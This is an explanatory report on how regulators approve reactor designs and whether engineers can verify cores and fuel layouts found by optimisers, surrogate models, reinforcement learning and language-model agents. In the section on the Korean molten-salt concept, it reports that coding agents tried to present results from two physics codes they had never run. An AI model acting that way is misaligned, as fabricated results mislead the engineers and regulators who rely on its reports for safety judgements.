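# Verifying AI-designed nuclear reactors: what human engineers can check and what explanations certification would require

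## How a reactor design is judged safe and approved

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction of splitting atoms and carries the heat away, usually to make electricity. In most countries, a government regulator must examine a power reactor's design and find it safe enough before anyone may build it. Engineers now use machine learning (programs that learn from data) to search for reactor designs, to predict how they would behave and to draft the written arguments that they are safe. Can human engineers verify such designs, and what explanation would a regulator need before approving one? The answer depends first on how regulators approve any reactor design, whether a person or a program produced it.

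The question became practical in 2026. In February the US Department of Energy published a roadmap whose nuclear part aims to make schedules at least twice as fast, using AI in design, licensing, construction and operation. According to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, the department promised "explainable AI", a term it applied to models trained to imitate physics programs, AI agents and digital replicas of plants, none of which obviously explains anything. In March a department team used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The department estimates that people normally need four to six weeks for this, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. In November NuScale Power (2026), which sells a small reactor that the US regulator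 has already certified, announced that it was extending an AI platform across its licensing, quality assurance and product development teams. The March test and NuScale's announcement mostly concern paperwork, while the department's roadmap also covers the reactor design itself.

### What happens in a reactor core

The core holds the fuel, which in most plants is pellets of uranium dioxide inside thin metal tubes called cladding. A coolant such as water flows between the tubes. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The *Full-Text Glossary* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, defines the reaction as self-sustaining when fission releases at least as many neutrons as the system loses through escape or through absorption in material that cannot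 split.

Engineers track this balance with k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power holds steady when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from balance, and operators adjust it with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Less than one per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds late, and ordinary control relies on that delay. If reactivity exceeds this small share, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, far faster than an operator could respond. Designers therefore try to choose materials and spacing so that the core loses reactivity by itself as it gets hotter.

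A reactor keeps producing heat after its control rods stop the chain reaction, which they can do in seconds, because the fragments left by fission are radioactive and release energy as they decay. After a long steady run, this decay heat is about 6.5% of the earlier power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. Each NuScale module produces 250 megawatts of heat at full power, so on these percentages it would still give off roughly 16 megawatts just after shutdown and 1 megawatt a day later. Without cooling, some cores reach dangerous temperatures within hours. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the plants failed to remove enough decay heat after the reactors had shut down.

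A designer therefore has to keep several quantities within limits at once. Three are enough for most of what follows: reactivity, the peak temperature of the fuel, and the flow of coolant. The peak temperature matters more than the average because a core with a safe average temperature can still melt at one hot spot. The quantities also affect one another, so a change that improves one can easily worsen another. Packing the fuel tubes closer together, for example, leaves less room for coolant, which raises the resistance that the pumps must overcome. In a water-cooled reactor it also changes reactivity, because the water slows the neutrons down and slow neutrons split uranium more readily.

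### Accidents, margins and layers

No one can test a design against every possible accident, so engineers and regulators agree on a list of "design-basis accidents" that a plant must be designed to withstand. Examples include a large pipe breaking and draining the coolant, the pumps losing power, and a control rod shooting out of the core. The NRC uses "beyond design-basis" for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study those sequences to learn what a plant could withstand.

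For each accident on the list, an analyst typically starts the calculation from an unfavourable state, assumes that some piece of safety equipment also fails, and follows temperatures and pressures through the event. The result has to stay below a limit. In an invented example, cladding starts to fail at 1,200 °C, the regulator sets the limit at 1,100 °C, and the calculated peak is 950 °C. The design has a margin of 150 degrees to the limit and 250 degrees to actual damage. If the calculation could be wrong by 200 degrees, the margin to the limit disappears even though the reactor is unchanged, because margin depends on both the plant and what people know about it.

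The list of accidents needs as much scrutiny as the calculations. In July 2026 the NRC proposed formal definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, built around "credible, realistic risks". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported that the commission called the choice of events a "critical prerequisite", since it determines which parts of a plant need the most stringent treatment and what those parts must be able to do. The commission also acknowledged that its present framework, which was developed around water-cooled reactors, can fit other designs poorly. Engineers therefore can't simply copy the list from an earlier reactor when they assess an unfamiliar one. Even a flawless calculation is of little use if it covers the wrong accidents, whether the design came from engineers or a computer search.

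Partly because lists are fallible, nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactivity. In a typical water-cooled plant, the fuel pellet traps most of the radioactive fragments, the cladding seals in the pellet, the steel vessel and piping enclose the coolant, and a containment building surrounds them all. Shutdown systems, backup water supplies and emergency plans add further protection. This approach depends mostly on the layers being independent, since two pumps on one power supply, for example, would both stop if that supply failed.

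The Canadian, British and American regulators expect the same principle to apply to AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) says that no layer should bear the whole burden, however robust it is. It also warns that using the same AI system at several reactor sites could lead to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections together. A similar problem can arise in design work. If one faulty calculation sets both the size of the backup cooling and the strength of the containment, the error can weaken both layers even though they are physically independent.

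### Approval in the United States

The applicant, the organisation seeking approval, must assemble a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough. In the United States, the safety analysis report serves most of this purpose. The regulator, which does not design the plant, reviews the argument, asks questions and may run its own calculations. It then approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions.

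The NRC's test is whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety. "Adequate protection" concerns how safe the plant is, and it doesn't require zero risk. "Reasonable assurance" concerns how well the commission can know that the plant is that safe. A very safe reactor could still fail the test if the applicant could not give reviewers sufficient grounds for believing it was safe. Most of the difficulty with AI-made designs lies in providing this assurance. The July 2026 proposal, which has 553 pages and 17 separate measures, keeps the "reasonable assurance" standard, as Power Magazine noted.

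Under the newest licensing framework, applicants must use a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience to show that safety features work. The NRC restated this requirement in a rule finalised in October 2026. The rule also allows applicants to rely on earlier authorisations of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants who do this must account for every relevant difference between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant. A design that has never been built has no operating experience of its own, so its safety case depends more on analysis and tests.

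An applicant can choose between several legal routes, all in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR):

- Part 50 is the traditional route, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, obtained a construction permit for a small boiling-water reactor in September 2026, only the second for a commercial advanced reactor project according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*. It still needs permission to run the plant.
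- Part 52 lets the NRC settle safety questions early. A vendor can win approval of a standard design before anyone picks a site, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate it.
- Part 53, which the NRC completed in March 2026, is open to any reactor technology and gives risk analysis a larger role. NEI Magazine (2026) described it as the first new licensing framework since 1989.

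The early approval of a standard design under Part 52 is called a design certification. Unusually, the commission issues it as a regulation, after a public rulemaking and a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body, as the NRC's *Issuance of standard design certification* explains. Under 10 CFR 52.54, the commission must find, among other things, that the applicant is technically qualified, that it has carried out its quality assurance programme, and that certification would not harm public health and safety. The NRC issued the first certifications for two large water-cooled designs in 1997 and for a third in 1999, according to its *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*.

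A utility that orders a certified design does not have to argue the design questions again, a protection lawyers call finality. This makes the first review unusually important, since a mistake missed then can reappear in every copy. It also makes later changes difficult, because altering the most tightly controlled design information can require an exemption. The NRC has proposed to loosen this after its experience with Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where some requests for changes may not have mattered to safety. Even so, it would be hard to adopt each slightly better core that a program can produce overnight, because certification fixes the design in law.

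Eligibility for certification does not depend on who or what produced the design. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, opens certification to "any person" with a design that differs significantly from existing water-cooled plants or uses innovative means to achieve safety. Novel designs do attract more scrutiny. In November 2026 the NRC moved to limit its advisory committee's work to "novel or noteworthy" issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports the commission's statement that first-of-a-kind designs remain within that scope. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

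It is less certain that the reviewers will have the time and experience to use their powers. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to decide on new-reactor licences within 18 months, as Power Magazine reported. Meanwhile, the agency is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced ones, and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports his remark and the NRC's insistence that nothing in its October rule lets it skip an independent review. The NRC can lose experienced staff and still review designs independently, but its duty to do so does little to determine how deep the review goes.

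### Approval in the United Kingdom

British nuclear safety law mainly sets goals. The organisation that runs a nuclear site must reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). It decides how to do so and defends that decision in its safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes principles to guide its inspectors' judgement, but an applicant can't gain approval simply by showing that it has met each one.

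A new design usually begins with the Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary process in which ONR examines the design before considering a particular site. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. This does not permit construction, for which the future operator still needs a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. ONR then controls progress through construction and commissioning by withholding its consent at agreed points until the safety case supports the next step.

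The British and American approaches differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. American applicants also have to exercise judgement, and Part 53 moves the NRC somewhat closer to the British approach. In Britain, critics complain that the applicant's freedom exists mostly on paper. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a taskforce on nuclear regulation, argued that safety cases had become paperwork for the regulator and should again be documents that operators themselves use. It also recommended that the industry adopt AI as a tool for safety experts. The difference still matters for a design produced by a computer search. An American applicant can make much of its case by showing that the finished plant meets stated requirements, whereas a British applicant must also be ready to explain why it did not choose something safer, and the program's ranking alone is a weak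 justification.

Approval in one country does not bind regulators in another. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC have said that each may want its own assessment of a use of AI that another has accepted. Countries also use different terms for approval. In this report, "design certification" always means the specific American approval under Part 52, which eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* now also provides for under Part 53. "Certification" alone means any regulator's approval of a reactor design, whatever the country or the name used there.

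### Who answers for the design

In both countries the applicant stays responsible for the plant's safety, and for demonstrating it, even if it hires consultants, buys software or has an AI system search for designs. When the NRC finished its October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors, it clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. That rule concerns evidence from other government departments, not AI. But if an applicant remains responsible even when a federal department has tested the reactor, it presumably also does when it relies on a supplier's software.

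The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC come closest to addressing the point directly. In a non-binding paper of principles, they place AI that helps to design safety systems among the uses where an undetected error could significantly affect safety, and they conclude that its outputs need a robust verification process. They also identify the one advantage that design has over live control of a reactor, which is that engineers have time to check a design before anyone acts on it.

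## What it means for AI to design a reactor

An applicant is responsible for its reactor however it was designed, but the checks the design needs depend on what the AI did. People use "AI-designed" for at least four jobs. A program may propose a shape or an arrangement of fuel, predict how well each proposal would perform, run the engineers' physics codes (programs that predict reactor behaviour by solving physical equations), or write the documents. Some projects combine several of these, and the decisions left to people vary by project.

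### Four jobs under one name

An optimiser proposes many candidate designs and keeps those that score best on a stated objective. People decide what it may change, what counts as a good score and which limits apply, and these choices largely determine the answer. *A strategy for automated core design*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses one optimiser to search for two kinds of core. The first can run for 24 months and is less likely to spill fuel fragments through burst cladding in an accident. The second has the longest possible run, regardless of that risk, and the search cannot determine which kind a utility should prefer.

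An optimiser can still surprise the people who set it up. *Stochastic gradient descent for optimization for nuclear systems* (2023) describes an AI system at the University of Tennessee that put a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, into a section of a neutron source meant for fast neutrons. The system could do this only because the people who defined the search had left that option open.

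An optimiser doesn't have to learn anything. The Oak Ridge search used simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck. An engineer can read every rule in such a program, but the rules don't explain why the chosen design works.

A surrogate model is trained to imitate a slower physics code. People choose the code, the training examples and the acceptable error, and decide when to go back to the full calculation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, trace the idea to neural networks that predicted the properties of refuelled cores in the twentieth century. They find a surge of publications since 2020 and conclude that the models still need to generalise better. A surrogate's errors affect which proposed designs are kept, even though the surrogate doesn't propose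 designs itself.

A language-model agent is a language model that runs other programs, reads their results and chooses its next step until it finishes a task. People set the goal, grant access to tools and decide where the agent must stop for approval. According to Sinha Roy's *Autonomous Design Optimization for Nuclear Energy (AutoDONE)* (2026), most valuable agents are only partly autonomous, because people still oversee the decisions with serious consequences.

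An AI drafting tool turns existing analysis into documents, as in the US Department of Energy's 208-page test. People still decide which safety claims to make and whether the evidence supports them. Drafting doesn't change the plant's design, so a reactor isn't AI-designed if the company used AI only to draft documents.

In fusion research, AI systems are already combining several design tasks. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes language-model agents that write the input for a physics code, run batches of simulations, train a surrogate model on the results and use it to search for better designs. An engineer reviewing such a system's work has to ask separately who chose the objective, who chose the training examples and who checked the selected design with the full physics code.

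### The Oak Ridge core

The Transformational Challenge Reactor was planned as a small gas-cooled reactor with 3D-printed parts. Reactor fuel normally comes in simple shapes, such as cylinders and plates, because factories can make them. Printing removes much of that restriction, so in *AI-based design of a nuclear reactor core*, Sobes, Hiscox and colleagues (2021) asked what shape the coolant channels should take if it could vary almost freely along their length.

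The team worked on a simplified version of the core, a cylinder one metre across and 80 cm tall. Hexagonal blocks stand in nine rings around a central block that contains no fuel. In each fuelled block, helium flows upwards through a channel in the middle of a hollow cylinder of fuel, with moderator around the outside. The optimiser could change only the width of the channel. It chose the radius at nine heights, 10 cm apart, and the radius varied linearly between them. All the blocks in a ring shared the same profile, so 81 numbers (nine radii for each of nine rings) defined each design. People had fixed the fuel, coolant, moderator and power (3 megawatts).

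Even this one feature is awkward to optimise by hand. A wider channel changes the cooling and, because the fuel's outer edge stays fixed, leaves less fuel at that height. That changes where the core produces heat and whether it can sustain a chain reaction.

Sobes and colleagues aimed to make the fuel temperature more even because uneven temperatures put mechanical stress on parts, but they did not calculate the stresses. For each short vertical segment of a block, they subtracted the lowest fuel temperature from the highest, and then averaged the differences. The core had to remain critical (k = 1), and each radius had to lie between 1 mm and 2.4 cm.

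Scoring a design properly required two physics codes. MCNP, which follows the random paths of individual neutrons, calculated where heat appeared. STAR-CCM+, a commercial program for fluid flow, then calculated how the helium carried the heat away and how hot each part became. Each flow calculation took about two hours on 16 processors, so running 10,000 designs one after another would have taken about 20,000 hours.

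The team therefore built a surrogate in two layers. The lower layer was a much simpler heat-flow model, with constants that the team fitted to the full simulations. It needed about 150 seconds per design on one graphics processor. The upper layer was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the score of a new design from its similarity to designs with known scores. If p is the list of 81 radii for a new design and pᵢ the list for a design that the team had already simulated, the predicted score is

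L(p) = Σ cᵢ exp(−½‖p − pᵢ‖²)

The exponential is 1 when the two designs are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they differ more. Training finds the weights cᵢ that make the formula match the known scores. It allows for error in the scores from the simple model but treats the full simulations as exact, so any mistake in the two physics codes passes into the surrogate.

The formula also predicts a perfect score of zero (lower is better) for designs far from every known one. The team partly guarded against this by running the full codes on the most promising candidates and adding the results to the training data before searching again. It reached its final design after four rounds, with about 10,000 surrogate evaluations and 100 full simulations. The surrogate was generally about 95% accurate on the objective and was least accurate near the coolant inlet.

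The average temperature difference was 842.1 °C for a design with straight channels of one radius and 291.35 °C for the optimised design. Sobes and colleagues call this a threefold improvement in the "temperature peaking factor". The figure is a spread in degrees, not a ratio of the peak to the average as the name suggests, so the hottest point did not fall to a third of its former temperature. The comparison is also generous to the optimised design, because the study did not test it against a core that varies the fuel from place to place, which engineers of water-cooled reactors already do to even out temperatures.

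Engineers can explain the broad result. The channels are wider in the middle, where the core produces the most heat, and narrower near the edge. Wider channels give the helium more surface to cool and leave less fuel to heat it, and both effects lower the central peak. The details are harder to explain, because each ring has its own profile rather than a scaled copy of another's. The search found a very good design but did not show that it is optimal, because there are too many possible designs to check. Even if each of the 81 radii could take only two values, there would be more than 10²⁴.

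The published account contains inconsistencies that a reviewer would need to resolve. The text divides the core's height into eight segments of 10 cm, but the formula for the objective uses ten segments of 8 cm. A later passage defines the score that the surrogate learned as the standard deviation of the fuel temperature, which is a different quantity from the one in the formula. The description of the core gives the fuel an outer diameter of 2.5 cm, but the limit on the channels implies a radius of 2.5 cm. The team published its code, which may settle these points. The inconsistencies do not show that the design is wrong, but they mean that a reviewer needs the actual input files as well as a description of the method.

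Nobody built this core. In 2020 the plan was to complete the reactor by 2023, according to POWER's *Nuclear Reactor with 3D-Printed Core Slated for Operation in 2023*. Late that year the Department of Energy told the programme to stop pursuing a reactor, when the design was up to 70% complete, as Betzler recalls in *Special issue on the Transformational Challenge Reactor* (2022). The paper by Sobes and colleagues came out almost a year after that decision. It describes simulations of steady operation only and defers testing the flow models against experiments on complete systems.

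The reactor that Oak Ridge had actually been designing also owed less to AI than the paper might suggest. Betzler writes that its designers preferred available and manufacturable parts to complex optimisation because they had only four years. The programme printed and tested components, and fuel-assembly brackets that it had helped to document went into the Browns Ferry power plant in Alabama. Betzler lists the brackets as a manufacturing achievement and does not credit AI with their design.

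### Reinforcement learning for fuel assemblies

Fuel arrangement is a more ordinary design problem with immediate commercial value. A fuel assembly is a bundle of fuel rods that operators load into the core as a unit. Designers choose each rod's enrichment (the share of uranium-235 in its uranium) and decide which rods contain gadolinium, a neutron absorber. A poor arrangement wastes fuel or makes some rods run much hotter than the rest.

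Radaideh, Wolverton and colleagues, in *Physics-based Reinforcement Learning Optimisation of Nuclear Assembly Design* (2021), treated assembly design as a game. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts a neural network to make actions that earn more reward more likely. The team started with a small boiling-water reactor assembly of 36 rods. Because the layout was symmetric, only 21 positions had to be filled, each with one of two enrichments.

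- The state was the current enrichment at each position, plus a marker for the position to fill next.
- The action was to choose 1.87% or 2.53% enrichment for that position.
- The reward was zero until the program had visited all 21 positions. A physics code called CASMO-4 then analysed the assembly, and the reward rose as the results came closer to targets for k, average enrichment and the power peaking factor, which is the power of the hottest rod divided by the average.

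There are only 2,097,152 ways to fill the small assembly, so the team calculated them all and knew the 59 best designs in advance, which designers can rarely do. It then tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), against simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm, which creates new designs by combining and mutating old ones. Each method could run CASMO-4 12,000 times, and each found at least one of the 59 best designs.

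The team then moved to a modern assembly with 92 fuel rods. The original game failed here, so the engineers used their own knowledge to restrict the corners to low enrichment and keep gadolinium in the interior, which still left about 10³¹ combinations. They also wrote rules into the reward, such as a penalty for placing two gadolinium rods side by side, because that suppresses power locally and forces other rods to run hotter. They first trained PPO on these rules without CASMO-4. In the main search, each method had 36,000 CASMO-4 runs to make the fuel last as long as possible within the safety limits.

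| Method | Acceptable patterns, small assembly | Large assembly, peaking factor below 1.6 | Large assembly, peaking factor below 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63 | 7,525 | 67 |
| Deep Q-learning | 27 | not reported | not reported |
| Genetic algorithm | 7 | 1,752 | 1 |
| Simulated annealing | 178 | 1,477 | 0 |

Simulated annealing found the most acceptable patterns on the small problem, and PPO found by far the most on the large one. Part of PPO's lead probably came from its practice, since in the main search the older methods had to satisfy the engineers' rules and the CASMO-4 limits at the same time. The table also doesn't measure how good each method's best pattern was. PPO's best had a calculated life of 1,478 days, against 1,450 for the team's reference, an existing commercial design. That is about 2% longer, an incremental improvement that could still be worth a lot of money.

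This work is easier to check than the Oak Ridge core because the team used CASMO-4, an established code, to analyse each pattern it counted as acceptable. Radaideh and colleagues warn against replacing licensed methods with black-box surrogates whose uncertainties nobody fully understands. But they modelled only a two-dimensional slice of one assembly, so an engineer would still have to find out how that assembly behaves alongside others in a full core.

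Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to that larger problem, in which a program decides where to put fresh and partly used fuel assemblies when operators refuel a pressurised-water reactor. *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a reward that falls as the cost of electricity rises and when a pattern breaches any of seven safety-related limits. For a value x that exceeds its limit c, the penalty is 25,000 × ((x − c)/c)². A 10% breach lowers the reward by 250 points, but a 0.1% breach lowers it by only 0.025. Any breach also forfeits a one-point bonus for satisfying every limit. People chose the weight of 25,000 after trying a range of values. Because a pattern can breach a limit slightly and still earn a high reward, someone has to check separately that the winning pattern satisfies them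 all.

### Language models in the design loop

Since 2025, researchers have used language models in several parts of this process. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a small language model as an optimiser in *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*. The model writes out a fuel lattice, a 17 by 17 grid, as a string of 289 symbols. Twenty-five positions are fixed guide channels, and each of the others can hold ordinary fuel or fuel with an absorber. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 lattices with exactly 16 absorber rods each. The team then asked for lattices with a k of 1.05, scored each attempt with the physics code OpenMC, and used the scores to adjust the model.

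Before this feedback, 89% of the model's lattices had exactly 16 absorbers and none had more than 18. Afterwards, its best designs had 28 to 35. These designs no longer followed a convention found in every training example, although the score never rewarded this change.

An engineer would find the discovery fairly easy to explain. Absorbers lower k, and none of the training lattices came within 0.11 of the target, so a design that met the target would need more absorbers. When the researchers set a random search to use between 20 and 40 absorbers, its best designs scored as well as the model's. The model produced usable lattices more often, since 20% of a random sample of its output came within 0.005 of the target k, against 5% for the random search with that range and 0.4% for a random search without it. But people could state the main thing the model had learned as one short rule and test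 that rule without examining the model's internals.

The same study shows how much a design depends on the objective. When the researchers removed the target for k from the score, four of five runs ended with no absorbers. A reviewer who saw only one of those lattices might suspect a fault in the model, when the cause was the missing target.

Language-model agents instead operate the simulation codes. *AutoSAM* (2026) presents an agent that writes input files for SAM, a code that simulates reactor systems. The engineer still decides what to simulate, but the agent's reading of the source documents determines what the code calculates.

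Yu and Jo (2026) went much further in *Application of LLM-Based Coding Agents to Nuclear Reactor Conceptual Design*. At the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to develop a reactor concept for a ship that carries liquefied natural gas. It is a fast reactor that uses molten chloride salt as fuel and would produce 100 megawatts of heat and 47 megawatts of electricity. The agents used OpenMC to simulate the neutrons and OpenFOAM to simulate the flow of the salt, wrote their own program to calculate mechanical stress, and produced a 306-page report over 27 versions. They needed only a few prompts to produce the first 150 pages.

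The reactor does not work because OpenMC gave a k of 0.933, below the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. Yu and Jo suggest changing the fuel composition and the reflector, the layer that sends escaping neutrons back into the core. The agents had also chosen a salt for the secondary cooling loop that melts at 657 °C, so it would have been solid at the loop's inlet temperature of 600 °C. At one point the agents tried to present results from two physics codes that they had never run.

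Most of these faults are easy to find for someone who knows what to check. The report gave the core's power density as 100 megawatts per cubic metre in one chapter and 31 in another. The core is a cylinder 1.601 m wide and 1.601 m high, so its volume is about 3.2 cubic metres, and 100 megawatts of heat gives a power density of about 31. An engineer can check this in a minute without knowing anything about language models. But the 306-page report contains many such calculations, and its polished writing makes the wrong ones hard to spot. Yu and Jo relied on experts to review each version, and they moved more than 700 separately typed values into a single shared file.

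At Idaho National Laboratory, AutoDONE has a narrower task. Engineers give it the layout and requirements of a plant system, and its agents search suppliers' catalogues for pumps, valves and other parts that fit. In a test case, the agents chose the components of a cooling-water loop and simulated its long-term operation. The tool is still a proof of concept, but Sinha Roy projects that it could cut the time from a conceptual to a final design from three months to two weeks once it is fully deployed and validated. The agents' choice of a pump is much easier to check than a new core shape, because a pump from a catalogue has a specification and usually a record of use.

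### Parts of reactors and whole reactors

A complete reactor design includes the core, the cooling and shutdown systems, the containment, the controls and an analysis of how they behave together in accidents. None of the projects above produced a complete design that works. The Korean concept has the widest scope, but its core cannot sustain a chain reaction. The Oak Ridge study optimised one feature of a simplified core and did not address the other systems. The fuel studies arranged rods or assemblies in layouts that people had already chosen.

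Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, reports a more ambitious plan by the Chinese Academy of Sciences to use AI throughout a reactor's life, from design to maintenance. She does not report a reactor that AI has designed.

AI's role is large enough to matter for safety. The arrangement of fuel affects which rod runs hottest, and one misplaced absorber can use up margin that the rest of the plant depends on. Regulators may well first encounter a design choice made by a machine-learning model in a routine fuel change rather than in a new reactor.

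It is unclear whether this has already happened. Sobes and colleagues, Radaideh and colleagues, and Yu and Jo do not report sending their designs to a regulator, but that is weak evidence about what companies have submitted. US certification is open to designs of any origin, so an applicant could include a feature chosen by a learning system and not publicize its origin.

The answer also depends on what counts as learning. Some utilities already plan their refuelling with ROSA, a program that combines simulated annealing with surrogate models, according to Radaideh and colleagues. Engineers then have to refine the chosen pattern with licensed codes. If a fitted surrogate counts as a learning system, one may have influenced fuel patterns in operating reactors years ago. But the published examples of neural networks that propose designs themselves are still research projects.

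## Checking a design without knowing how it was found

US certification is open to designs of any origin, so a reviewer may have to judge a core without knowing that an optimiser shaped it. Engineers already use design verification, in which people other than the designers check that a finished design meets its requirements. This works well for some requirements, but for others it has worked partly because new reactors usually resembled old ones. When a design is unfamiliar, reviewers may therefore also need to understand the optimiser.

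### What the American rule requires

The rule is Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which contains the NRC's quality assurance requirements for nuclear plants. It obliges applicants to check that a design is adequate and gives three examples of how to do so:

- In a design review, engineers go through the drawings, assumptions and calculations and look for mistakes.
- In an alternate or simplified calculation, someone works out the answer by a different method, such as a second computer program or a page of arithmetic.
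- In a test, someone builds the part or a prototype and measures what it does. If a test replaces the other checks, it has to cover the most adverse conditions that the design allows for.

People other than the original designers must check the design, but they may work for the same organisation. None of the three methods requires them to know how the designers reached their answer. For example, a reviewer can recalculate the thickness of a pipe without knowing whether the designer used a textbook, copied an old drawing or guessed.

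The NRC's July 2026 proposal would add Appendix T, an optional alternative to Appendix B. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* distinguishes verifying a design, which means showing that it conforms to its specifications, from validating it, which means showing that the developed or built part performs its safety function. A part can match its specifications and still fail to perform its safety function if the specifications left something out. Analysts also use "validation" to mean comparing a calculation with measurements.

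### When the designer is a program

Criterion III bars "those who performed the original design" from checking it. If an optimiser performed the design, a literal reading would let anyone in the company sign as the independent checker, including the engineer who wrote the objective, set the limits and picked the winning candidate. That would defeat the purpose, because this engineer is the person least likely to notice a mistake in the objective.

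The equivalent rule for storing spent fuel, 10 CFR 72.146 (reproduced by FindLaw), is more helpful because it says the checkers must be people other than those "responsible for the original design". A program can't be responsible in this sense, so the phrase refers to the people behind it. A sensible reading of Criterion III would therefore treat the people who chose the objective, limits, training examples and final candidate as designers. This is an interpretation, not settled law. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* notes that the NRC's framework does not explicitly address AI.

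Criterion III also assigns the checking to "individuals or groups", which ordinarily means people. They could use a second AI system as a tool, but it would add little independence if it ran on the same language model as the designer, because both may well miss the same mistake.

Appendix T would add a requirement for applicants to document and control any software they use to verify or analyse a part of the plant. An optimiser that only proposes shapes arguably does neither, but the physics code that scores the shapes clearly analyses them. On that reading, the controls would apply to the physics code but could exclude the optimiser.

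### The argument that origin does not matter

Human designers can't fully explain where their ideas come from either, and regulators have never asked them to. This makes it tempting to treat the optimiser as one more source of ideas. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: The requirements are complete, so a design that meets all of them is safe enough.

Premise 2: Engineers can check each requirement on the finished design.

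Premise 3: The tools they use for checking give the right answers for this design.

Premise 4: The checkers are independent of the designers and competent to judge this design.

Conclusion: Engineers can judge whether the design is safe enough without knowing how anyone found it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. American officials seem broadly sympathetic to it, or at least do not think that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. A data scientist at the NRC said a review had found the agency's regulations "fairly flexible enough" to adapt to AI (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). In its status report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory is more cautious and expects the use of AI in design to bring additional requirements.

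**Are the requirements complete?** An AI-designed reactor has to meet the same rules as any other, and those rules draw on decades of accidents, tests and near misses. A gap in them that let through an unsafe AI design would also let through an unsafe human one, so the remedy would be to fix the rules rather than investigate the designer.

This reply overlooks that gaps do less harm when designers stay close to what they know. Experienced engineers avoid sharp inner corners because cracks start there, leave room for an inspection probe, and prefer an alloy that has already been used in hot water for forty years. They learned these habits by building plants and by inspecting and repairing them as they aged, and they leave some of the habits unwritten because everyone in the trade follows them. An optimiser follows only the rules its users give it. The University of Tennessee search put a moderator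 into a section meant for fast neutrons because its users had assumed a rule against this but hadn't written it down.

The written rules also fit less well as designs become less familiar. An NRC report examined the General Design Criteria, the agency's basic requirements for reactor designs, which it wrote with water-cooled plants in mind. The report concluded that slightly more than half could apply to other types of reactor and that the rest needed changing or replacing. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made a related point in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter on the July proposal. Existing rules require applicants to consider a total loss of AC power and a failure of the control rods to shut the reactor down. Those requirements grew out of experience with water-cooled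 reactors, and the committee thought it was not obvious that they would be enough for designs with new coolants and little operating history. It also found draft guidance on siting unclear about sudden rises in reactivity without a shutdown, which in some very small reactors could do far more damage than a loss of cooling.

As a defender of the argument could point out, most of this applies to novel human designs too. A reviewer of an unfamiliar design has no history to rely on. A new core shape has none even if a person drew it, while a pump from a catalogue has plenty even if an AI agent picked it. But a program can move far from past experience in one night without anyone having decided that it should.

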